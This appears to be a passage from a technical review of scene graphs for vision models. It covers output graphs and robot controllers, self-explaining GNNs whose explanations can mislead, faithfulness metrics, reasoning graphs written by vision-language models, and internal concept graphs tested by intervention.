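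Success rates were low for all three, but the subgraph had the highest average, and extra objects hardly affected its success rate. Removing nodes at random reduced success to 5.5%, so the choice of nodes matters.

The graphs in this comparison used the true outlines of the objects. When a detector supplied the outlines instead, controllers with full graphs succeeded 12.3% to 12.5% of the time, less often than the controller with image features. The graph controllers had been trained on true outlines, so training them on detected ones might recover some of the loss.

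When closing a single door, the system selected almost only the nodes for the robot's base and gripper, and left out the cabinet and microwave whose doors it had to close. It still succeeded in 65.5% of attempts, compared with 60.0% for a version that usually included them. Mattes and colleagues conclude that the robot had learned a fixed movement, which works because doors tend to be in similar positions in the data. They note that a filter designed to select sensible objects would have included the door and hidden this problem.

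This is a plausible conclusion, but the missing door node doesn't prove it. The scoring network processes all the nodes before any are removed, and the scores of the remaining nodes affect the numbers that reach the controller. If the scoring network compares nodes with each other, as networks of this type usually do, the gripper's score could depend on the door's position. The part of the image around the robot may also show some of the door. Moving the door while leaving the robot in place would test this. If the robot's movements follow the door, information about it must be reaching the controller.

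A node's name, such as "drawer", also leaves out information that helps the controller. When Mattes and colleagues replaced the image features with object names, so that each node contained only a name and a box, the full graph's success rate fell from 17.0% to 11.1%.

### Subgraphs that encode the answer

In a self-explaining GNN, an extractor selects a subgraph, and a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph alone. Users see the subgraph as the explanation. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that this subgraph can be completely unrelated to the reasons for the decision.

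In their example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have nothing to do with the answer. The extractor can learn to count the red and blue nodes itself and then select a single node as a signal:

| Graph | Selected node | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| at least as many red nodes as blue | green | "no" |
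| more blue nodes than red | violet | "yes" |

The model is always right, and the classifier uses only the selected node. But the explanation "because of the green node" is useless, since the graph would have contained a green node whatever the answer was. The extractor did the counting, and the explanation leaves out the nodes it counted. The two signals could also be swapped without affecting accuracy, much like the symbols in a reasoning shortcut.

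Azzolin and colleagues prove that five existing self-explaining GNNs can make the best possible predictions while giving misleading explanations. The proof assumes that every graph contains a separate uninformative node for each class and that the extractor makes definite choices. They then deliberately trained three types of network to give misleading explanations by penalizing them for selecting any nodes other than the intended ones. With one exception, the networks learned to select the intended nodes almost perfectly, and accuracy usually stayed about the same. Someone could use this method to hide that a model relies on a person's sex or ethnicity.

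The problem also arose without deliberate manipulation. On images of handwritten digits that had been converted into graphs, one network was right 86.8% of the time even though its explanations highlighted parts of the background. Its accuracy alone would not have revealed that these explanations were meaningless. Another network, trained on the same images, selected the digits themselves and was right 94.7% of the time.

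### Tests that miss these explanations

Faithfulness metrics, which check how predictions respond to changes in the input, should catch such cases. If an explanation contains everything the model needed, changing the rest of the graph should make no difference. Azzolin and colleagues applied several metrics to the networks they had trained to mislead, so a good metric should have rejected nearly all the explanations. These are the shares rejected for one of the networks, SMGNN:

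| What the metric does | Red and blue nodes | Digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everything outside the explanation | 12% | 88% | 59% | 8% |
| Replaces the rest with part of another graph | 0% | 99% | 99% | 14% |
| Removes edges at random | 0% | 99% | 72% | 4% |
| Tries many partial removals (the new metric) | 48% | 100% | 96% | 54% |

Each of the older metrics can miss a bad explanation. For example, the extractor selects green for a graph with five red and three blue nodes because there are at least as many red nodes as blue. Removing edges changes nothing, because the extractor only counts nodes. Removing all the red and blue nodes leaves zero of each, so the extractor still selects green and the explanation passes. Removing only three red nodes would have revealed the problem, because the extractor would have counted two red and three blue nodes and selected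 violet.

The new metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test, looks for such cases. It considers every smaller graph that still contains the explanation and uses the one that changes the prediction the most:

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

where G is the original graph, R the explanation, f the whole model and d the difference between two predictions. Trying every G′ would take too long, so the program tried 50 per graph. Larger samples raised the rejection rate to about 65% where it had been lowest.

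The metric is deliberately strict. A partly deleted graph can look so unusual that the model changes its prediction for that reason alone, and the metric may then reject a faithful explanation. It also can't detect irrelevant additions to an explanation. One network gave the entire graph as its explanation for every film review, and the metric rejected none of them because nothing was left to remove.

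### What a strict bottleneck guarantees

A bottleneck is strict if the part of the model that makes the decision receives only the subgraph. Two scenes with identical subgraphs, including all the numbers on the nodes, must then lead to the same decision.

The guarantee doesn't cover how the system chose the subgraph. In the example with red and blue nodes, the bottleneck is strict, but all the reasoning happens before it. A node's numbers may also contain more information than its name suggests, a problem called concept leakage. And the decision may depend on only one of the selected nodes, even though the reader sees several.

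Fixing the graph's contents before training the decision-making part removes one of these problems. If a frozen detector produces the nodes and the system passes all of them on, the selection can't encode the answer. But the graph is then larger and includes many irrelevant objects. If the system has to learn which nodes to keep, researchers need to change the nodes it left out and rerun the whole system. Rerunning only the classifier would reveal nothing, since it never received those nodes.

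### Graphs written beside the image

Vision-language models can write a scene graph as part of their reasoning, but systems differ in how much the answer depends on it. The method in *360° Image Perception with MLLMs* (2026) first gives the model the graph as text and instructs it to indicate if the graph doesn't contain enough information. The model receives the image only in that case. In *Dive into the Scene* (2026), the graph only guides which parts of the image the model examines, and the model may depart from the graph when it conflicts with the image.

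*SceneAlign* (2026) uses graphs to help a model write examples of correct reasoning. It reports that unnecessary objects in these graphs do little harm, because the model relies mainly on the image and the question. The model may therefore be ignoring correct entries in the graphs too.

Better answers after training with graphs don't prove that a model relies on the graph it writes. *Scene Graph Thinking* trains a model to name the relevant objects, with their boxes and depths, before it answers. After the first phase of training, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 83.2% of the questions correctly on V*, a test about small details in large images. The same model reached 79.1% when trained on the answers alone, and 79.9% when the objects' names were added without their locations. Training with graph nodes therefore helped, mostly when the nodes included locations. But it may have improved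 the model's perception in general, in which case the model's answer about a new photograph might not depend on the nodes it writes.

In one example from *Scene Graph Thinking*, the model works out whether a jar is to the left of a pitcher. It writes that the jar spans horizontal coordinates 564 to 671 and the pitcher 770 to 908, and concludes that the jar is on the left. Swapping the two objects' boxes in the written reasoning and letting the model continue would show whether the answer depends on them. If the model still answers "left", it probably took the answer from the image.

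Checking the written graph against the photograph can't replace this test. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) notes that a model can reach a correct answer through steps that don't match the image, or a wrong answer through steps that do. It calls reasoning "visually faithful" when the steps match the image, but that match doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

Some researchers have begun to alter the steps instead. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) measures how much a model's answer changes when only the written part or only the visual part of its reasoning is altered. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) runs a similar test on models that generate images as intermediate steps. Deleting the text between steps, or changing "left" to "right" in it, only partly disrupted the later steps. Deleting the intermediate images or adding strong noise to them did more damage. The text seems less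 important than the images in these models, but this may not hold for models that write detailed graphs.

The most relevant experiment on scene graphs is by Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*. One model wrote graphs of the objects in 16 frames from each of 274 indoor scans, and another, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 2,362 questions about them. The researchers gave the second model the frames, the graph or both, and in one condition they replaced the graph with one from a different scan:

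| Input | Overall score | Counting questions |
|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Frames and the correct graph | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| Frames and another scan's graph | 43.8 | 37.3 |
| Correct graph only | 28.6 | 12.1 |

Adding the correct graph made the answers worse, and a graph of the wrong rooms made them no worse than the correct one did. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the extra text may distract the model from the frames, that the graph may contradict the frames, or that the model may not use the graph's contents at all. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Similar averages could also hide changes in individual answers, since a correct but incomplete graph might help with some questions and mislead the model on others. The model that answered the questions also didn't write the graphs, and it might use its own graphs differently.

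The same researchers found that graphs did help when the model had no view of the scene. They trained a model to answer questions about a walk through several rooms in simulated homes, giving it a blank image instead of the view. It answered 64.8% of the questions correctly with no graph, 71.4% with the original graphs, 75.9% with improved ones and 83.4% with perfect ones. The graph's contents therefore affected accuracy, but a model could guess most of the answers from the questions alone, so a correct answer alongside a correct graph is weak evidence that the model used the graph.

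Pandey and colleagues suggest more precise controls, such as filler text of the same length and graphs whose entries have been shuffled between objects. For the street image, a researcher could change "person, riding, bicycle" to "person, near, bicycle" in the model's own graph, keep the photograph the same, and ask the model whether the bicycle is moving. The control would be to replace "riding" with a synonym. If the answer changes with "near" but not with the synonym, the model is using that edge.

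## Graphs built from inside the network

An internal graph is meant to describe how a network recognises the contents of an image. Changing "riding" to "near" in a model's written graph can show whether the answer depends on the text, but not how the network recognised the rider. In an internal graph, a node can be a filter, a single neuron, or a direction in activation space (a pattern of activity across many neurons), and each edge shows the measured influence of one node on another in a later layer. The graph for "bicycle" might connect a node for spokes to a node for wheels. It might also include a node for tarmac, which rarely appears in an output graph because few detectors treat tarmac as an object.

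Two inputs can have the same output graph but different internal ones. Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, gave a video model two bowling clips, one where the ball hit the pins and one where it rolled into the gutter. The model labelled both "bowling", but the difference between its activations for the two clips grew from about 75 in layer 5 to over 250 in the last layer. With only one pair of clips, it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the outcome rather than the bowler, the lane or the camera.

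### Part graphs and imitation

Early internal graphs had nodes for the parts of an object. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (2017) presented the idea, and *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested it on four networks. A single filter may respond to both the head and the neck of a horse, so the method splits each filter into a set number of patterns, up to 40 in VGG-16. It starts at the top layer and works down. In each layer, it keeps the patterns whose position relative to patterns in the layer above is stable across images.

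To check whether a node always marks the same part, Zhang and colleagues measured its distance from a bird's head, back and tail, as a share of the image's diagonal, and calculated how much these distances varied. In VGG-16, the average variation was 0.064 for nodes and 0.140 for whole filters. The variation was lower for nodes partly because the method selects patterns with stable positions.

The edges record that two patterns appear together at a typical distance, so an edge between a horse's ear and its face doesn't show that the network uses the ear to recognise the face. The method also deliberately ignores backgrounds, and the researchers had fine-tuned the networks on photographs cropped to the animal.

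Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, tied the graph to a classifier's answer. Their system, VRX, uses the classifier's own features to find the most important visual concepts for each class, such as the grille, bumper, wheels and ladder of a fire engine. It looks for these concepts in a new photograph and arranges them in one graph per class, with their positions stored on the edges. It then trains a GNN to reproduce the classifier's scores from these graphs by minimising

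L = ‖σ(G(h)) − σ(F(I))‖₁

where F(I) stands for the classifier's scores for image I, G(h) for the GNN's scores for the graphs h, and σ for a normalisation. The bars mean that the program adds up the absolute differences over all classes. Finally, VRX uses the GNN's gradients to give each concept and edge a positive or negative contribution.

This training rewards fidelity, because the loss compares only the two models' answers. If every boat in the data is on water, a GNN can match a classifier that relies on water by using the shape of the hull instead. Matching is also easier than it seems, because each node starts with 2,048 numbers that the classifier computed. The edge weights belong to the GNN, and the loss does not ensure that the classifier combines its concepts in the same way.

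VRX also restricts concepts to the foreground. Without this filter, the concepts for "ambulance", a class with only 50 training images, fell mostly on the background. Ge and colleagues treated this as a fault in the concept search, but the classifier may have been using the background.

They did test their explanations on the classifier, using 119 photographs that it had misclassified. When they replaced the part that VRX identified as the cause of the error with a better example from another photograph of the correct class, only 5 photographs remained misclassified. With random patches, 117 remained misclassified, and replacing parts that VRX rated as good left 115. VRX can therefore find places where a change affects the classifier. But the random-patch result suggests that removing the identified part was rarely enough. The corrections came from adding strong evidence for the right class,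 which might have worked even if the old part hadn't caused the error.

### Finding the nodes

Three newer methods measure influence in the classifier itself. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) describes how a network recognises a whole class. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) usually starts from one photograph and finds a separate graph for each concept in it. The Interlayer Concept Graph in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) traces individual images through a set of concepts that all classes share.

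| Method | Node | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Concept Connectome | a typical activation for a group of similar image regions | how often the earlier concept favours the later one |
| Granular Concept Circuit | one neuron | how much a neuron falls when an earlier one is switched off |
| Interlayer Concept Graph | a typical activation for a group of similar positions | how much the earlier concept contributes to the later one |

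The program builds a connectome from 50 images of a class. In the highest layer under study, it groups positions with similar activations into regions, and it divides these further in each lower layer. For each region, it then blanks the rest of the image and runs the result through the network again, so that the surroundings can't affect the activations. Finally, it clusters the regions from all the images. Each cluster's centre becomes a node, and people can look at the regions in the cluster to see what the node represents.

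In a Granular Concept Circuit, a neuron is one channel of a convolutional network or one hidden dimension of a transformer. The search begins with neurons whose activation for this photograph is in the top 1% across the dataset.

Kim and colleagues collect 50,000 activations per layer, one from each image, favouring positions that contribute to the network's answer. They cluster these activations and approximate each one as a weighted sum of a few cluster centres. This loses much of the information. In the eight layers they report for ResNet50, the relative error was between 0.37 and 0.69, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from replacing everything with zeros. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent activations with few active features, did worse in most layers, with errors of up to 1.90.

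### Measuring the edges

To calculate an edge in a connectome, the program trains a linear classifier to distinguish the earlier concept from random images. This gives a direction V in the earlier layer. For each example x of the later concept, the program asks whether a small step along V would bring the later layer's activations f(x) closer to the later concept's centre q. The edge weight is the share of examples for which it would:

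e = (number of x with −∇‖f(x) − q‖ · V > 0) / (number of x)

The published formula lacks the minus sign that the paper's description requires. If a step towards "asphalt" brings 45 of 50 examples closer to "wheel on the road", the edge has a weight of 0.9. The weight measures only how often the step helps, so 45 tiny effects count the same as 45 large ones.

Kwon and colleagues set the earlier neuron's activation to zero and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. If one falls from 5.0 to 3.5, its raw score is 1.5, which the program divides by the sum of all such scores. Neurons whose activation rises get a score of zero, so the graph leaves out any suppression of one neuron by another.

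The two neurons joined by an edge must also share enough of the images that activate them most. If 20 of the earlier neuron's top 50 images are also in the later neuron's top 50, the overlap is 0.4. This check is meant to remove connections between unrelated concepts, which Kwon and colleagues call spurious. But switching off the earlier neuron has already shown that it affects the later one. A neuron for water, whose top images show swimming pools and waterfalls, might strongly affect a neuron for boats and still fail the check. The filter makes the graph easier to understand but probably less complete.

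The Interlayer Concept Graph uses integrated gradients. The program scales the approximated activations from zero to full strength and adds up how sensitive the later concept is to the earlier one along the way:

contribution = u × ∫₀¹ ∂S(αX̂)/∂u dα

Here u is the earlier concept's weight at one position, X̂ the approximated activations, α the scale, and S a measure of how well the resulting activations match the later concept. The edge is the sum over all positions. Because the calculation uses X̂, it describes how the network would process the approximation. Kim and colleagues present the result as a source of plausible explanations and say they do not claim "formal causal identification".

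### What happens when researchers switch parts off

Kowal and colleagues suppressed one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers and measured accuracy over 50 classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions, so the nodes matter to the network. Their evidence for the edges is weaker. Image regions for concepts with stronger paths to a class tended to have higher logits for that class, but this correlation doesn't test any single edge.

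Their graphs also show how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. In the last layer, the networks typically had about two concepts per class, one for the foreground and one for the background. For "tow truck", regions with roads, trees and people strongly influenced the answer, which a method limited to the foreground would miss.

Kwon and colleagues switched off all the neurons in an image's circuits and compared the result with switching off equally many others. These are the average logits over 100 images:

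| Neurons switched off | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| In the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Chosen at random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain important neurons, but comparing them with random neurons favours the circuits, because the search starts from neurons that are unusually active for the image and switching those off removes more activity. A fairer control would use equally active neurons from outside the circuits. When the researchers removed edges in order of strength, performance fell steadily, though an older gradient-based method gave slightly steeper curves. In a study with 33 people, 70% judged that the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than a connectome did, which is evidence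 that the circuits are plausible.

For the Interlayer Concept Graph, Kim and colleagues removed earlier concepts from 100 images, most important first, and measured how quickly the match with a later concept declined. Integrated gradients produced the fastest decline of the attribution methods they compared. The test again started from the approximated activations, so it shows which method best explains the approximation.

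### Following object queries through a detector

These methods explain classifiers, but a detector needs an explanation for every box. DETR-type detectors start with a fixed number of object queries, each a list of numbers that comes to represent a candidate object. A series of decoder layers refines the queries, and a box and class scores can be read from each query after every layer.

Shi and Ma (2026), in *Reading Decoder Trajectories*, use these intermediate results to judge which small objects to trust. They run the detector on an enlarged image and calculate two numbers for each query:

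a = (IoU₁ × IoU₂ × IoU₃)^(1/3)

c = (r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄)^(1/4)

The first, a, measures how much the query's box overlaps with its previous version in the last three steps. In the second, c, r is the final class's score in a layer divided by the highest class score in that layer. The combined evidence is √(ac). If the overlaps are 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and the final class has half the top score in one layer and the top score in the next three, then a is 0.95, c is 0.84 and the combined evidence is 0.89.

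Queries that settle early are more often right. Shi and Ma sorted small candidate objects into five equal groups by the evidence that their queries settled early. On COCO, 1.35% of the lowest group and 17.62% of the highest matched a human-annotated object. On VisDrone's aerial photographs, the figures were 4.82% and 30.84%. The comparison doesn't hold the final confidence score constant, so part of the difference may arise because the detector already scored stable queries higher.

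The evidence hardly improved detection. For the detector RT-DETR, average precision on COCO rose from 53.09% to 54.18% with the enlarged image alone, and to 54.21% when the trajectory correction was added. On the other two datasets, the correction slightly reduced average precision. A larger effect was impossible because the settings let the correction change any score by at most about 5%.

A graph of these trajectories could have one node per query and layer, but its edges would show only that a box settled, not why. Shi and Ma changed the image size but did not directly alter the queries. Testing whether the rider's query influences the bicycle's would require altering the rider's query in one layer and checking whether the bicycle's changes in the next.

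### The intervention test

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the general procedure: propose internal variables, derive predictions from them, then intervene on the network to test the predictions. For a graph, this means removing or changing a node, predicting the effect on the output, making the matching change in the network, and comparing the two. If F is the network's logit for a label, x an image and v a node, the measured effect of changing the node to v′ is

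Δ_F(x, v) = F(x with v changed to v′) − F(x)

If Δ_G(x, v) is the change that the graph predicts, the graph's error is

error = average of |Δ_G(x, v) − Δ_F(x, v)|

over the images and nodes tested. In words, it is the average gap between the predicted and the measured change.

Take an invented photograph of a boat on a lake. The detector gives "boat" a logit of 2.3, which is a score of 0.91. It has no category for water, so the output graph contains a single node, "boat". An internal graph has nodes for water, hull and mast, which add 3.0, 1.0 and 0.3 to a starting value of −2.0. A researcher replaces the activations for each node in turn with values from a photograph that lacks the feature:

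| Node changed | Predicted change | Measured change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | −3.0 | −2.8 | 0.2 |
| Hull | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mast | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.6 |

The average error is 0.3. The graph's estimate for the water is correct, but its estimate for the mast is too low. Without the water feature, the logit is −0.5 and the score is 0.38, so a threshold of 0.5 would delete the boat from the output graph. The original output graph did not show that the label depended on the water.

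Suppose a GNN with only foreground concepts has learned to imitate this detector by giving the hull 3.7 and the mast 0.6. The total is again 2.3, and the GNN's fidelity on photographs of boats on water could be perfect. But it predicts that removing the hull will lower the logit by 3.7, while the measured change is 1.1.

Many published graphs can't be fully tested this way because they don't predict the size of an effect. A weight of 0.9 in a connectome predicts only that the earlier concept usually has a positive effect on the later one. Researchers can still check whether the nodes with the highest weights have the largest effects. An output graph can't be tested this way either, because its nodes don't correspond to parts of the network, but repainting the lake as a car park and running the detector again would provide similar evidence.

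### How internal graphs can mislead

People usually name the nodes, and they can choose a wrong name even when the measurements are correct. Kim and colleagues call one feature "Despair". In one photograph, it was most active on an irrelevant patch of background, although the pixels that caused the activation showed spilled pills. Tracing activations back to pixels helps people avoid bad names, but a reader could still reasonably call this feature "pills".

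A neuron can respond to several features, so switching off a "water" neuron might also remove part of a feature for sky. The water feature may also be spread over many neurons, so that the others continue to carry it. Using directions instead of neurons reduces these problems, but the search may miss the relevant direction. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) warn of this risk for sparse autoencoders in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*.

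Networks often have several routes to the same answer, and a graph can omit some of them. Cirillo and colleagues gave a network images of two sounds, rain and a vacuum cleaner. They copied activations from the vacuum cleaner run into the rain run, one module at a time. Copying any one of the first three feed-forward modules changed the answer from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner". A graph containing only the first module would pass this test but omit two others that can have the same effect.

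Removing a part can also understate its importance if the network has backup routes. When Chereddy removed the 10% of image patches that contributed most to "bowling", the logit fell only from 17.00 to 16.66 in one clip and from 16.52 to 16.50 in the other. These patches were unnecessary as long as the others remained, but the network may still have used them when present.

Interventions can also push the network outside its normal range. If a neuron's activation is usually between 4 and 6, setting it to zero may give later layers a value they have never received. If the "boat" logit then falls, this unusual value might be the cause. One can instead use the neuron's average activation or its activation for another image, but even these can produce unusual combinations, such as a lake's water activations in a photograph of a kitchen. *From Approximation to Emergence* also lists identifiability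 as a limitation, because different internal graphs may account for the same observations.

### Cost, access and readability

Internal graphs take much more work than output graphs. A connectome for one class takes about 15 minutes for four layers and 36 hours for all layers on one graphics card, while a program can build an output graph from a detector's boxes in a fraction of a second. Cirillo and colleagues rate the computing cost of mechanistic methods as medium to high, partly because causal tests have to go through the components one by one. Attribution patching reduces this cost by estimating the effects of all replacements from two forward passes and one backward pass:

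ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂f · (f(x̃) − f(x))

where M is a measure of the output, and f(x) and f(x̃) are a component's activations for two inputs. If the gradient is 0.5 and the activation would rise by 4, the estimated change is 2. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same during the whole change, so important results still need a real intervention.

Output graphs also require less access to the network. They can be built from the detector's outputs alone, while internal graphs require the network's activations and usually either its gradients or the ability to change those activations.

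Output graphs are also easier to read, at least when they are short. In ResNet50, the connectome for a single class averaged 10.4 concepts in the first of four layers and 3.0 in the last. People have to work out what each concept means from sample images. Kwon and colleagues found 17 circuits for one photograph of a scoreboard. Kim and colleagues show only the top five concepts per layer, which makes their graph readable but leaves out most of the network.

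An output graph is enough to find photographs of boats, but an engineer checking whether the detector will recognise a boat on a trailer needs to see the water node in the internal graph. The engineer could first use output graphs to find boats that the detector misses, then build internal graphs, which take more computing time, for a few of them.
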